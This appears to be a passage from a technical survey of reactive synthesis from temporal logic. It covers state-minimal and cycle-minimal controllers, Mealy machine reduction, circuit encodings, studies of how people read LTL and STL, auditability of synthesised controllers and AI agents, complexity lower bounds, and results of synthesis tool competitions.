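To see that two states are not enough, first suppose that both clients stop making requests. A correct arbiter must then grant each pending client exactly once and grant nobody else, because the response formulas require these grants and the new formulas forbid any others. So if two histories leave different sets of clients pending, the arbiter must behave differently after them, even though the later inputs are identical. It can do this only if the two histories lead to different states, so each set of pending clients that can occur needs at least one state of its own.

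At least three such sets occur in any correct arbiter. At the start no client is pending, so the empty set occurs. Suppose both clients then make a request at every step. At most one of them gets a grant each time, so at least one client is pending after every step. If the same set of clients were pending after every step, the clients in it would never receive a grant, which would violate their response formulas. So at least two different non-empty sets occur in addition to the empty one.

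Adding a requirement can never lower the minimum number of states, because every machine that satisfies the longer specification also satisfies the shorter one. Adding an assumption can never raise it. Suppose the engineer assumes that the two clients never make requests at the same step, and the specification becomes "if the assumption holds, so do the guarantees". One state is now enough, since the machine can turn on $g_1$ exactly when $r_1$ is on and $g_2$ exactly when $r_2$ is on. If both clients make requests at once, the assumption fails and the machine grants both, but it still counts as correct and state-minimal.

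When the minimum number of states is surprisingly small, the engineer should check whether the formula is missing something or an assumption is too strong. An arbiter with two states cannot record which requests are waiting, so an engineer who expected it to track them could tell from the state count alone that something was missing from the formula.

### Eight machines with the same number of states

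The three-state arbiter is one of exactly eight smallest machines for its specification, if machines that differ only in their state names count as one.

With only three states, each state must stand for exactly one set of pending clients, and one of those sets is empty. The other two states cannot be "client 1 pending" and "both pending". If they were, client 1 would wait forever while client 2 kept making requests, because granting client 1 would leave only client 2 pending, and no state represents that. The same argument with the clients swapped rules out "client 2 pending" and "both pending", so the three states must be those in the table.

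A client that is already pending must get the grant at the next step. If it didn't, the machine would stay in the same state, and the environment could repeat the same input forever. That leaves three choices, all in the state where nothing is pending:

- If client 1 alone makes a request, the machine can grant it at once or one step later.
- The same choice exists for client 2.
- If both clients make a request, either can go first.

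These choices are independent, which gives $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ machines. All eight satisfy the specification, and the refutation at two states proves that they are all minimal. The solver may return any of them. An auditor therefore can't tell from a certificate of correctness and minimality whether client 1 has priority, or whether the arbiter makes a client wait when the resource is free. An engineer who cares about these choices can add them to the specification, which in this case requires no extra states.

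### Bounding the number of cycles

Machines with the same number of states can also differ greatly in how those states connect. Finkbeiner and Klein (2016), in *Bounded Cycle Synthesis*, measure this by the number of simple cycles, which are routes that return to their first state without visiting any other state twice. The count ignores input labels, so two transitions between the same pair of states count as one connection.

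The method limits both the number of states and the number of cycles. To count cycles, it adapts a 1970 algorithm by Tiernan. The algorithm picks a state, follows every route from it that doesn't repeat a state, and counts the ways these routes can lead back to the start. It then deletes that state and repeats the process on the rest of the graph until no states are left. The routes explored from each starting state form a tree. In the synthesis version, the solver must find these trees along with the machine and its annotation. Extra constraints ensure that the trees include every route and that at most $m$ edges lead back to a starting state. The trees serve as a certificate for the number of cycles, as the annotation does for correctness.

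Finkbeiner and Klein compared three methods on TBURST4, a component of the AMBA bus controller.

| Method | States | Cycles | Time to find the machine (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game-based synthesis (Acacia+) | 14 | 61 | 0.6 |
| Bounded synthesis | 7 | 19 | 8.3 |
| Bounded cycle synthesis | 7 | 7 | 206.6 |

Bounding the cycles cut their number from the 19 left by bounded synthesis to seven, without adding a state. The solver showed in 6.3 seconds that six states are too few, so seven is the proved minimum. Finkbeiner and Klein also call seven cycles the minimum, but the experiment doesn't prove this because their query for six cycles reached the 1,000-second limit without an answer.

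Across the 14 benchmarks, the cycle bound reduced the number of cycles in seven and never required more states. It made no difference on an encoder benchmark, which needs a machine in which every state leads directly to every other. With four states, such a machine has 24 cycles. Acacia+ produced far more complex machines on some benchmarks. For the smallest arbiter, it returned a machine with 26 states and 5,439,901 cycles, although two states and three cycles are enough.

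Minimising cycles can also remove behaviour that the engineer wanted. For the original arbiter specification, the request-sensitive machine has three cycles: one that stays with client 1, one that stays with client 2, and one that switches between them. The alternating machine, which ignores requests, has only one. Both machines have two states, so plain bounded synthesis may return either, but if it also minimises cycles, it returns the alternating machine. For the stricter specification, four of the eight smallest machines have four cycles and four have six. One of the machines with four cycles serves client 1 at once but makes client 2 wait a step even when nobody else wants the resource.

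Finkbeiner and Klein prove that for some realizable specifications, every implementation has at least triply exponentially many cycles in the length of the formula. The number of states can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, and the number of cycles can in turn be exponential in the number of states. A machine with $n$ states, each with at most $m$ successors, has at most $(m+1)^n$ simple cycles. Every realizable specification has an implementation with at most triply exponentially many cycles, so this is the worst case.

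The proof starts from a specification that forces one very long cycle. It then adds a new input $a$, a new output $b$ and the requirement $\Box(a \leftrightarrow \bigcirc b)$. The machine must remember the latest value of $a$ wherever it is on the cycle, so each state on the cycle splits into two. The environment's input determines which of the two comes next at each step, so one cycle of length $L$ becomes at least $2^L$ cycles. Since $L$ can be doubly exponential, the number of cycles can be triply exponential.

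The fewest states and the fewest cycles are sometimes incompatible. Finkbeiner and Klein give a specification with three stages:

1. At the first step, output $c$ is on and output $b$ is off.
2. For the next $k$ steps the machine reads an input $a$ and repeats each value on $b$ one step later, with $c$ off throughout.
3. The machine then turns $c$ on and $b$ off for one step, after which it may do anything.

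The copying stage needs two states for each step, one for each value of $a$, so there are $2^k$ routes through it. The first and last stages require the same outputs, so they can share a single state. Sharing the state gives the smallest machine, with about $2k$ states, but it turns every route into a cycle. If the last stage has its own state instead, which repeats forever, the machine has one cycle. For $k=10$, one extra state reduces 1,024 cycles to one. No machine achieves both minima, so the engineer has to choose between fewer states and fewer cycles.

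### Minimising a machine that already exists

Game-based tools minimise their machines in a weaker sense, by merging states afterwards, so the result depends on the machine they started with.

For example, the three-state arbiter also satisfies the original specification, which allows unrequested grants. A tool that started from this machine and merged equivalent states would keep all three, because no two behave alike, even though the original specification can be implemented with two states.

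Merging can remove more states if the starting machine permits several outputs for the same state and input, a case that Renkin, Schlehuber-Caissier and colleagues study in *Effective Reductions of Mealy Machines* (2022). States that behave differently can then merge if they share a permitted output for every input and their successors can merge too. Checking states in pairs is not enough. If one state permits outputs A or B for some input, another B or C, and a third A or C, then each pair shares an output, but no output is permitted in all three.

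The smaller machine does only what the original permitted, but it may have lost some of the alternatives, so it is compatible with the original but not necessarily equivalent to it. In Renkin and colleagues' worked example, a machine with seven states shrinks to three, and the states can be grouped in more than one way to achieve this. Their exact algorithm tries one state, then two, and so on, which proves that the result is minimal relative to the given machine. A machine with fixed outputs is easy to minimise, but this problem is NP-complete, so Renkin and colleagues also offer a faster method that may not reach the minimum.

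*SemML 2.0* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop, 2026) extends this approach in a current synthesis tool. The tool's game solver returns a strategy that may allow several correct choices in the same position, and the tool chooses outputs only after merging states. This lets it find smaller machines than tools that restrict the outputs earlier, but it still searches only among the behaviours that the solver's strategy allows.

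The usual quality score for such tools compares a solution's size $s$ with the size $r$ of the best known solution, which may not be the true minimum. The score is $2 - \log_{10}\frac{s+1}{r+1}$. In their experiments, Křetínský and colleagues took $r$ from the best of the four tools they compared. SemML's average of 1.92 for Mealy machines shows that it usually matched or came close to the best of the four, but all four may have missed a smaller machine.

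### Transition labels and circuit size

A machine with the fewest possible states can still have a huge transition table. The SemML score measures the size of a Mealy machine as its states plus its edges, and the number of edges depends on what a label may contain. Many tools allow only a list of inputs that must be on or off, such as "$r_1$ on, $r_2$ off", while SemML allows any Boolean formula. Suppose a controller must turn on an output exactly when an odd number of ten clients are making requests. One state is enough with either kind of label. With formulas, the machine needs two edges, one for the odd case and one for the even case. With lists, each case needs 512 edges, because every list has to fix all ten inputs. The labels in the two-edge version are much longer, though.

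Hardware engineers usually care more about the size of the circuit than about the number of states. They measure size by counting logic gates and latches, which store one bit each. To build a circuit, a tool assigns each state a pattern of bits. The circuit is correct as long as no two states share a pattern, but Křetínský and colleagues note that a good assignment can make it drastically smaller.

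Luttenberger, Meyer and Sickert (2019), in *Practical Synthesis of Reactive Systems from LTL Specifications via Parity Games*, tested how minimising the states affects the circuit. Their tool, Strix, extracts a Mealy machine from a game and can minimise it before building the circuit. It can either number the states in order or use a structured encoding, which stores each component of the specification automaton's state in separate bits. The table gives the number of gates and latches for some of the benchmarks where the choice mattered most:

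| Benchmark | Numbered, not minimised | Numbered, minimised | Structured, not minimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| full_arbiter_6 | 373 | 3,865 | 758 |
| KitchenTimerV3 | 48 | 1 | 64 |
| TorcsSteeringSmart | 4,963 | 67 | 5,131 |
| load_balancer_8 | 12,903 | 3,751 | 512 |

With numbered states, minimising before building the circuit gave a smaller circuit in 157 cases and a larger one in 27. For the six-client arbiter, it made the circuit ten times larger. Luttenberger and colleagues explain that merging states can destroy a regular structure that the circuit could have used. They also suspect that a constraint solver's solution rarely has a structure that is easy to recover. BoSy, which uses such a solver, produced a circuit with 117,163 gates and latches for the same arbiter, but it still produced a smaller circuit than Strix on 101 benchmarks.

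These differences also affect the correctness check. A model checker verified the 373-element arbiter circuit but timed out after an hour on the version with minimised states. Circuit size doesn't reliably predict whether the check will finish in time either. For the seven-client arbiter, the model checker timed out on a circuit with 911 gates and latches but verified a structured one with 1,080.

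## Does a small machine make a controller easier to audit?

A machine with fewer states might make it easier for an auditor to check that the machine satisfies its formula, predict what it will do, or explain what it did in a past incident. It cannot help the auditor judge whether the formula expresses what the owner wants, because the formula is the same however many states the machine has.

### How well people read and write temporal logic

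Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, tested how well people understand LTL. The project began after two of them attended a robotics talk whose introduction to LTL contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. They first collected questions and answers from 90 students in a university logic course, to find out where people go wrong. They then put selected questions to three further groups, who made these errors:

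| Participants | Wrong when explaining a formula in English | Wrong when writing a formula from English |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had met LTL before | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

The formulas were short and mostly about three coloured lights, but the researchers still got more than a quarter of the formula-writing questions wrong. Writing the formula is the part of synthesis that a person has to do.

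The most common writing error was leaving out "always". Suppose an engineer makes this mistake in both response formulas for the arbiter and writes $r_1 \to \Diamond g_1$ and $r_2 \to \Diamond g_2$. The formulas now cover only requests at the first step. A two-state machine can grant client 1 once and then grant client 2 forever, and a model checker will confirm that it satisfies the formulas. The intended specification also needs at least two states, so the state count doesn't reveal the mistake.

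Many people also read "until" as "weak until", which allows the second event never to happen. Half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 made this mistake. It also appears in print. *Modeling compliance specifications in linear temporal logic, event processing language* (Czepa, Amiri and colleagues, 2019) gives "not activity 2, until activity 1" as the correct formula for the rule that activity 2 must not happen unless activity 1 has already happened. By the paper's own definition of "until", this formula also requires activity 1 to happen at some point, which the rule does not.

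### Judging whether a specification is good enough

An auditor can read every symbol in a formula correctly and still miss a bad behaviour that the formula allows. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested whether people notice such behaviours in specifications written in signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL that adds numerical signals and time limits. Each of the 62 participants saw maps of a capture-the-flag game and specifications for one team's moves. For each specification, they had to decide whether every plan that satisfied it would win, some such plan could lose, or no plan could satisfy it.

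On average, participants got 45% of their 30 cases right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" could have expected to score about 50%. Participants leaned towards that answer. They were usually right about valid specifications, but when a specification allowed a losing plan, they were wrong more often than right. This is the more dangerous error in an audit because it means approving a specification that permits a failure.

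Participants more familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher (rank correlation 0.28). However, the 13 who knew the field were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. Presenting the specification as English text or as a decision tree made no significant difference, and neither did its length or nesting. But the specifications had only 17 to 49 symbols, so this is weak evidence that complexity doesn't matter for larger ones.

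Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, ran a similar experiment with 55 people, who had to answer "valid" or "invalid". Two of the three groups had to produce three winning runs that the specification allowed before answering "valid", or one losing run before answering "invalid". For one of these groups, software also checked that the runs satisfied the specification.

| Group | Correct answers | Average time (minutes) |
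|---|---|---|
| No runs required | 62% | 20 |
| Runs required, not checked | 66% | 36 |
| Runs required and checked | 67% | 40 |

All three groups did better than the 50% expected from guessing, but the differences between them were not significant. Where nobody checked the runs, wrong answers about invalid specifications were more likely than right ones to come with properly constructed runs. This makes sense, because three winning runs do not show that a losing run is impossible. One participant took a better approach and imagined that the robot was trying to get caught, which is much like how synthesis treats the environment.

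Most participants in these two experiments came from the general public, and they worked on a simple game without a model checker. Professional auditors with good tools might do much better. But there is little evidence either way, because researchers have mostly assumed that formal specifications are readable. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal logic was interpretable, and none had tested the claim on people other than their authors.

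### Help with the formula

Giving engineers fixed phrases instead of operators can reduce mistakes. Czepa and colleagues asked 215 computer science students to formalise compliance rules in one of three languages: LTL, a query language for event streams, or property specification patterns. The patterns are phrases such as "a precedes b" and "a leads to b", each with a standard translation into logic. The translation of "request 1 leads to grant 1" already includes the "always", so the engineer cannot forget it. The pattern-based answers were more correct overall, although the more advanced students seemed to do equally well with the query language.

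Patterns can still mislead people. In *An Empirical Study of the Intuitive Understanding of a Formal Pattern Language*, Henkel, Hauff and colleagues found that people understood the commonly used patterns well, but they warn that a pattern's formal meaning may differ from what a reader takes it to mean.

A tool can also show the engineer examples of what a formula allows. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, which generates a signal that satisfies a given formula. If the signal looks wrong, the engineer revises the formula and tries again. The developers found this useful when they formalised driving scenarios, but this is their impression, not the result of a controlled test. Hurley and colleagues suggest automatically showing people edge cases. This seems more promising than asking people to invent examples, since they tend to stop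 at the behaviours they expect.

A vacuity check detects when a machine satisfies a formula vacuously, meaning that some part of the formula makes no difference to the result. To test whether the request matters in $\Box(r_1 \to \Diamond g_1)$, a tool replaces $r_1$ with *true* and model-checks the machine against the stronger formula $\Box\Diamond g_1$. The alternating arbiter satisfies this too, which shows that it ignores requests. The request-sensitive arbiter fails the stronger formula because it can stay with client 2 forever if client 1 never makes a request. Both machines have two states, so size alone does not distinguish them. The check would also flag the faulty machine that grants client 1 only once, because that machine satisfies $\Diamond g_1$ with or without a request.

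Engineers can run related checks before synthesis. If the assumptions contradict each other, every machine satisfies "if the assumptions hold, so do the guarantees". A requirement is redundant if it must hold whenever all the others do. A satisfiability solver can detect both problems, and *STLSat* (2026) describes earlier work that reduced vacuity and redundancy checking for STL to satisfiability in this way. These checks catch formulas that require less than they seem to, but not a non-vacuous formula that requires the wrong thing.

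### Checking that the machine conforms

A smaller machine helps more with checking conformance. A model checker performs this check, and halving the number of machine states halves the maximum size of the product graph. This benefit doesn't always carry over to hardware, where minimising the states can make the check harder, as the previous section's circuits show.

The auditor also needs to know that the system in use is the machine that the model checker verified. If the code is available, an engineer can compare it with the table. The three-state arbiter has four possible inputs in each state, so there are 12 cases to compare. If the auditor can only send inputs and watch the outputs, they have to assume something about the system's size, because it could behave correctly for a million steps and then change. *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* (Chow, 1978) showed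 that a finite set of tests is enough if the tester knows an upper limit on the number of states and can reset the system. The number of tests grows with the size of the machine, so having few states helps.

### Predicting what the machine will do

The claim that fewer states make a synthesised controller easier to read appears to be untested. No published experiment seems to have compared how well auditors predict the behaviour of correct controllers that meet the same specification but have different numbers of states.

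The closest evidence comes from UML statecharts, which are software engineers' diagrams of how a system moves between states. In *The impact of structural complexity on the understandability of UML statechart diagrams*, Cruz-Lemus, Maes and colleagues (2010) used data from three experiments to study what makes these diagrams hard to understand. Size and control flow had a significant effect, as measured by features such as the number of states, events, guards (conditions on a transition) and transitions. This gives some support to the idea that small machines are easier to read. But the measure combines states with other features, and a synthesis tool can reduce one feature while increasing another. Engineers also usually give states meaningful names, whereas a solver labels them $t_0$ and $t_1$.

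Evidence is mixed on whether grouping related states makes a large diagram easier to read. Cruz Lemus, Genero and colleagues (2009) found that grouping seemed to help people only with acquiring knowledge from a diagram, and doubted that it helped them understand or remember it.

Merging states can even make a machine harder to understand. *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* describes this problem in machines extracted from neural networks, where minimisation combined states with different meanings. It can also happen in synthesis. In the three-stage specification from the previous section, the smallest machine uses one state for both the first and the last stage, so an auditor who knows only that the machine is in this state cannot tell whether the job is starting or finishing.

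Some easily understood rules need a large machine. Suppose a customer service agent must give a customer's address when an authorised employee asks, unless that customer has requested erasure. With ten customers, the controller must remember which of them have requested erasure, so it needs $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ states. No smaller machine works, because any two sets of erasure requests require different answers about at least one customer. But the controller is equivalent to ten copies of a two-state machine, one for each customer, so a reader who understands one copy can understand the whole controller.

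### Programs and step-by-step explanations

The erasure rule would be much shorter as a program, with one variable for each customer. Gerstacker, Klein and Finkbeiner (2018), in *Bounded Synthesis of Reactive Programs*, adapt bounded synthesis to produce programs. They argue that synthesised code is hard to read because synthesis tools generate state machines, which have no loops or variables. Their method produces programs in a small language with Boolean variables, assignments, "if", "while", and commands for reading inputs and setting outputs.

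The solver looks for a program whose size is within a given bound. Gerstacker and colleagues tried two encodings. One uses an automaton that simulates the program's execution by walking up and down its syntax tree. The other is closer to ordinary bounded synthesis and uses constraints that directly describe the program and the graph of its runs. The direct encoding performed much better in their experiments.

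Their paper illustrates the language with a program that does the following forever:

1. It reads $r_1$ and $r_2$.
2. If $r_1$ is on, it turns $r_2$ off.
3. It outputs $r_1$ and $r_2$.

If the outputs are grants, a reader can see from the second line that client 1 always has priority. Client 2 may wait forever, so the program does not satisfy the full arbiter specification. But the program uses the same variables for requests and grants, so $r_2$ changes meaning halfway through. This saves variables but makes the program somewhat harder to read, so the smallest program is not necessarily the clearest either.

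*Explainable Reactive Synthesis* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and Torfah, 2020) leaves the result as a state machine and explains how it was built. The method starts with a simple version of the specification and a simple machine, then adds requirements one at a time. Whenever the machine violates a new requirement, the method repairs the machine and justifies the repair with a counterexample trace.

For the arbiter, the process could start with mutual exclusion alone and a machine that never grants anything. When the engineer adds response 1, the counterexample is a run where client 1 requests a grant and never gets one, and the repair is to grant client 1 at every step. Adding response 2 then produces a counterexample where client 2 waits forever, and the repair adds a second state that grants client 2. The auditor learns why each part of the machine is there, and also that client 1 goes first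 because its requirement was added first, which the finished machine does not show.

### Explaining a past event

Because a Mealy machine is deterministic, an auditor can recover each state and output by replaying a complete log of its inputs from the initial state. The auditor can also change the input at one step and see what the machine would have done instead.

Suppose both clients of the three-state arbiter request a grant when no earlier request is pending. Client 1 gets the grant, and client 2 has to wait. Replaying the step with client 1's request, $r_1$, turned off gives client 2 an immediate grant, so client 1's request caused the delay. The replay doesn't explain why the solver gave client 1 priority.

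The outputs alone would not be enough for this. If the log shows only that the arbiter granted client 1, any of four rows in the arbiter's table could have applied. The next state depends on whether client 2 was requesting a grant, which the log would not show.

Replay works as well with a thousand states as with three. A smaller machine is easier to follow by hand, but it may keep less information about the past. The state "client 2 pending" does not record when client 2 sent a request, or whether it sent more than one. The machine omits these details because its future behaviour does not depend on them, but an auditor investigating a complaint may well need them.

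### What auditability means for AI agents

Recent work on AI agents uses "auditable" mainly to describe the records an agent leaves behind. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, consider a company's agent that reads customer records and sends an email, which turns out to contain information that it should not have disclosed. They call a system accountable if an auditor can establish whether it followed the policy and who or what was responsible. Auditability is the property that makes this possible: the system must preserve and provide enough trustworthy evidence. It has five dimensions, and a synthesised machine contributes to them unevenly:

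| Dimension | What the auditor asks | What the machine provides | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Its outputs, if the inputs are known | A log with details such as the recipient and the data sent |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Its state at each step | Records of retries, approvals and handovers outside the machine |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | A precise formula and a proof for the controller | The facts that the formula refers to, for the actual run |
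| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Nothing | Identities and a record of who delegated what to whom |
| Evidence integrity | Can the record be trusted? | A partial consistency check | Protection against tampering, such as digital signatures |

The consistency check in the last row replays the recorded inputs through the machine. If the machine's outputs differ from the recorded ones, either the log is wrong or the system did not follow the machine. Someone who changes the recorded inputs and outputs so that they still match the machine would escape this check, so the log still needs its own protection. Nian and colleagues report that checking actions before execution and keeping tamper-evident records added a median of only 8.3 milliseconds, so such records need not add much delay.

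They do not treat interpretability as a separate dimension, because they consider it largely covered by whether the record contains the fields needed to reconstruct each action. By this definition, an agent that runs on an inscrutable neural network can be auditable, and a readable controller is not enough if the agent keeps no logs. The definition seems right for assigning blame after an incident, but it leaves out the auditor who wants to know before deployment what the system could do, and a verified controller is most useful for that purpose.

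Missing records can also make a simple policy impossible to check. Nian and colleagues allow three verdicts: the run complied, it violated the policy, or the record doesn't contain enough evidence to decide. If a payment log omits invoice numbers, for example, an auditor cannot tell from it whether the agent paid an invoice twice.

Even with a complete log, an auditor may not be able to tell whether a controller satisfies a liveness property, because a request still waiting when the log ends might be granted later. An arbiter with $n$ states has a deadline of $n$ steps for each grant, so the auditor can detect a missed grant once the deadline passes, which happens sooner when $n$ is smaller.

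*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) shows how an outsider might check an agent's log. It formalises four principles from EU data protection law: consent, purpose limitation, data minimisation and the right to erasure. A monitor checks the agent's messages and tool calls against these rules and can block or edit them. For example, if a user says they agreed to marketing yesterday and the agent tries to send a marketing email, the monitor blocks it unless the application's own consent system has recorded the agreement.

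The monitor keeps one trace of the events it allowed and another of everything it observed, including blocked events and why it blocked them. The auditor needs the second trace because the first omits the agent's blocked attempts to break the rules.

Kahani and colleagues wrote the policy in three forms. A Python program enforces it while the agent runs. An outside auditor can use standard software to run the second form, written in the policy language Rego, on a stored trace. An independent monitoring tool can check the third, a set of formulas in a temporal logic that can refer to individual people and data. All three gave the same verdict on every event in every trace they checked.

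This agreement makes an error in any one version less likely to go unnoticed, but it is weaker than a model checker's proof, which also covers traces that nobody has tested. It also doesn't show that the trace is accurate. All three versions depend on the same labels for what data each message contains and what purpose it serves, so if a label is wrong, all three can give the same wrong verdict.

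## How large can the smallest controller be, and how far do the tools reach?

The arbiters so far needed two or three states. Other specifications that fit on one line need billions of states, and no synthesis method can avoid this, because every correct machine needs that many.

### Why synthesis is harder than model checking

LTL model checking is in PSPACE, which means that an algorithm can solve it with memory polynomial in the length of the input. LTL synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete, which means that an algorithm can solve it in doubly exponential time, roughly $2^{2^n}$ steps for a formula of length $n$, and that it is at least as hard as every other problem solvable in doubly exponential time. No algorithm can therefore solve every instance in singly exponential time. The proof of this lower bound does not depend on unproven conjectures such as the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

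The upper bound comes from the game-based method. The nondeterministic automaton for a formula of length $n$ can be exponentially large, and a deterministic automaton has to track every state the nondeterministic one could be in, which gives up to $2^{2^{O(n)}}$ states. The controller can reuse these states, so every realizable formula has a controller of at most doubly exponential size. In *The Blow-Up in Translating LTL to Deterministic Automata*, Kupferman and Rosenberg proved a matching lower bound of $2^{2^{\Omega(n)}}$ for the deterministic automaton, so no translation can avoid this growth in general.

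Finkbeiner and Klein argue that comparing the two problems this way is unfair to synthesis. A model checker's input includes the machine, so a machine with a billion states makes the input enormous. A synthesis tool's input is only the formula, however large the machine it may have to write down. Much of the apparent gap therefore comes from the size of the output.

An algorithm can't escape the lower bound by leaving the machine unwritten, though. Merely deciding whether a controller exists is also 2EXPTIME-complete.

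### A controller that has to remember a list

Suppose the environment lists some $n$-bit words, one per step, and then asks whether a particular word was on the list. The inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ spell the current word. The input $q$ is off while the environment is listing words and on when it asks its question. The controller must answer at the same step, by turning on its output $y$ if the word appeared earlier and leaving it off otherwise. In LTL, this is:

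$$\Box(q \to \bigcirc\Box\neg q)\;\to\;\Big(\Diamond(q \land y)\;\leftrightarrow\;\Diamond\big(\neg q \land \Diamond q \land \bigwedge_{i=1}^{n}(x_i \leftrightarrow \Diamond(q \land x_i))\big)\Big)$$

The first part assumes that the environment sends at most one query. The rest requires the controller to answer "yes" if and only if, at some step before the query, every bit matched the corresponding bit of the queried word.

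A correct controller needs a separate state for every set of words that the environment could have listed. If two histories list different sets, some word $w$ is in one set but not the other, and the environment can now ask about $w$. The input is the same after both histories, but the correct answers differ, so the controller must be in different states. There are $2^n$ words and so $2^{2^n}$ sets, including the empty one, and all of them can occur. One state per set is also enough, since the controller can look up the answer and may do anything after that.

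| Bits per word | Possible words | Fewest states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 32 | 4,294,967,296 |

Each extra bit adds one short clause to the formula and squares the number of states the controller needs. Bounded synthesis could only add work here, because for $n=3$ it would have to prove that 255 states are too few. In the arbiter experiment described earlier, the solver took 36 seconds to rule out seven states.

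Kupferman and Rosenberg's own formulas describe a similar list, but spell each word letter by letter. Specialists make mistakes in LTL too. Tourneur and Duret-Lutz (2017) had to correct errors in the published formulas, some of them typos, before they could add the formulas to Spot, the software library that includes the synthesis tool ltlsynt.

Other specifications force the same growth. Finkbeiner and Klein describe a monitor that must remember, for each possible set of open requests, which other requests have come in since. *Approximating Optimal Bounds in Prompt-LTL Realizability in Doubly-exponential Time* (2015) gives another example, in which the environment runs a binary counter with exponentially many bits and the controller must mark any counting errors.

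The number of states can make a controller look harder to understand than it is. For $n=5$, a programmer could write the word-list controller in a few lines, using a checklist of 32 boxes that it ticks as words arrive. The four billion states are the different ways to tick those boxes. But however the controller is written, it needs at least $2^n$ bits of memory while running, which is about 137 gigabytes for 40-bit words.

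An engineer may be able to avoid the problem by changing the task. If the environment names the word first and lists the others afterwards, the controller only has to remember one word. For $n=5$, this takes 33 states: an initial state and one for each word.

The controller can also hand some of the work to the environment. *Synthesis with Guided Environments* (Kupferman and Leshkowitz, 2025) studies systems that give their users instructions, such as a clinic's sign that sends vaccine patients to the first floor and pharmacy customers to the second. The controller can tell the environment how to set some outputs and what to remember. In the extreme case, where it can delegate every output, it tells the environment to run a correct controller. This makes the controller small, but it moves the memory to the environment, and an auditor would have to check that the environment follows its instructions.

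### What current tools can solve

Few practical specifications are as bad as the word list. The main test of synthesis tools is the annual reactive synthesis competition, SYNTCOMP. *Natural Synthesis* (2026), which mainly studies reasoning models on the same benchmarks, gives the 2025 results for conventional tools. Each tool had 60 minutes and 160 GB of memory for each of 1,586 specifications. The winner, ltlsynt, solved 1,297 and SemML solved 1,295, about 82% each.

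A difference of two specifications is weak evidence that one tool is better than another. According to Křetínský and colleagues, who develop SemML, new benchmarks in the 2025 competition triggered a crash in their tool that was trivial to fix, while ltlsynt had not changed since 2024.

The programme of SYNT (2026), an annual workshop on synthesis, lists a talk on the 2026 competition results for 25 July 2026. The organisers do not seem to have published a ranking yet.

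Both leading tools use the game-based method. Tools based on bounded synthesis won earlier competitions, but Křetínský, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2025) report in *SemML* that Strix, a game-based tool, has since significantly outperformed them. The change came from better translations of LTL into deterministic automata, which can now be orders of magnitude smaller than before. Strix won the LTL tracks every year from its release in 2018 until it stopped taking part in 2023.

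Strix and SemML also avoid building the whole automaton when they can. The newer translations label each automaton state with the formulas that remain to be satisfied, and SemML uses these labels to decide where to look first. For the formula $\neg a \lor \Box\Diamond(a \land \bigcirc b)$, where the controller sets $a$ and $b$, turning $a$ off at the first step satisfies the formula immediately, while turning it on leaves a task that the controller must repeat forever. SemML ranks such options with a machine-learning model trained on synthetic formulas.

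SemML's search for a controller then proceeds as follows:

1. At each of the controller's positions, it explores only the highest-ranked move. At each of the environment's positions, it explores every move.
2. Once no explored position lacks the moves it needs, a game solver checks whether the controller can already win. It counts every unexplored position as a loss for the controller.
3. If the controller can't win yet, SemML goes back to some of the controller's positions, adds the next-best moves and continues from there.

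The tool runs a corresponding search for the environment. A bad ranking from the learned model makes the search slower, but it can't make the tool accept an incorrect controller, because the game solver has to confirm the win against every move by the environment.

By contrast, ltlsynt builds the whole automaton, but it first checks for an obvious strategy. This check helps with a family of specifications that require each input to equal a particular output at every step. The controller needs only one state because it just copies signals, but the automaton becomes extremely large as the number of signals grows. On some of these specifications, ltlsynt finishes in under a second, while SemML and Strix time out.

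For SemML 2.0, released in April 2026, Křetínský and colleagues ran four tools on 1,585 specifications from the 2025 competition, with a limit of 30 minutes each. They counted how often each tool decided whether a controller exists, how often it produced a Mealy machine, and how often it produced a circuit. For an unrealizable specification, the machine or circuit is a winning strategy for the environment.

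| Tool | Existence decided | Mealy machines | Circuits | Relative size of machines | Relative size of circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemML 2.0 | 1,412 | 1,391 | 1,375 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| SemML 1.0 | 1,361 | – | 1,273 | – | 4.2 |
| Strix | 1,346 | 1,314 | 1,330 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| ltlsynt | 1,319 | 1,204 | 1,213 | 2.1 | 5.2 |

The last two columns convert the quality scores described earlier into ratios. A value of 2.0 means the tool's controllers were, on geometric average, about twice as large as the smallest that any of the four tools found. The averages cover only the realizable specifications that each tool solved, so failing on hard cases does not worsen a tool's ratio.

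SemML 2.0 solved the most specifications in all three categories. Its Mealy machines were also clearly the smallest, while its circuits were about as small as Strix's. It decided 136 specifications that ltlsynt could not, but ltlsynt decided 43 that SemML 2.0 could not. Many of those 43 were arbiters and similar designs where a tool has to examine the entire state space, so exploring selectively only adds work. ltlsynt could often determine that a controller exists for these designs but not extract one.

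The benchmarks also vary widely in difficulty, which the totals don't show. All four tools solved 924 of the specifications in under ten seconds, and no tool solved any of another 128 within the limit. That leaves 533 that can show differences between the tools. An engineer whose specification resembles the easy majority can expect an answer almost at once, but the overall success rate is a poor guide to whether the tools can solve an unusual one.

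### Which tools prove that a machine is minimal

None of the four tools compared here proves that its machine has the fewest states of any correct machine. BoSy can prove this when it raises the bound one state at a time, and so can bounded cycle synthesis.

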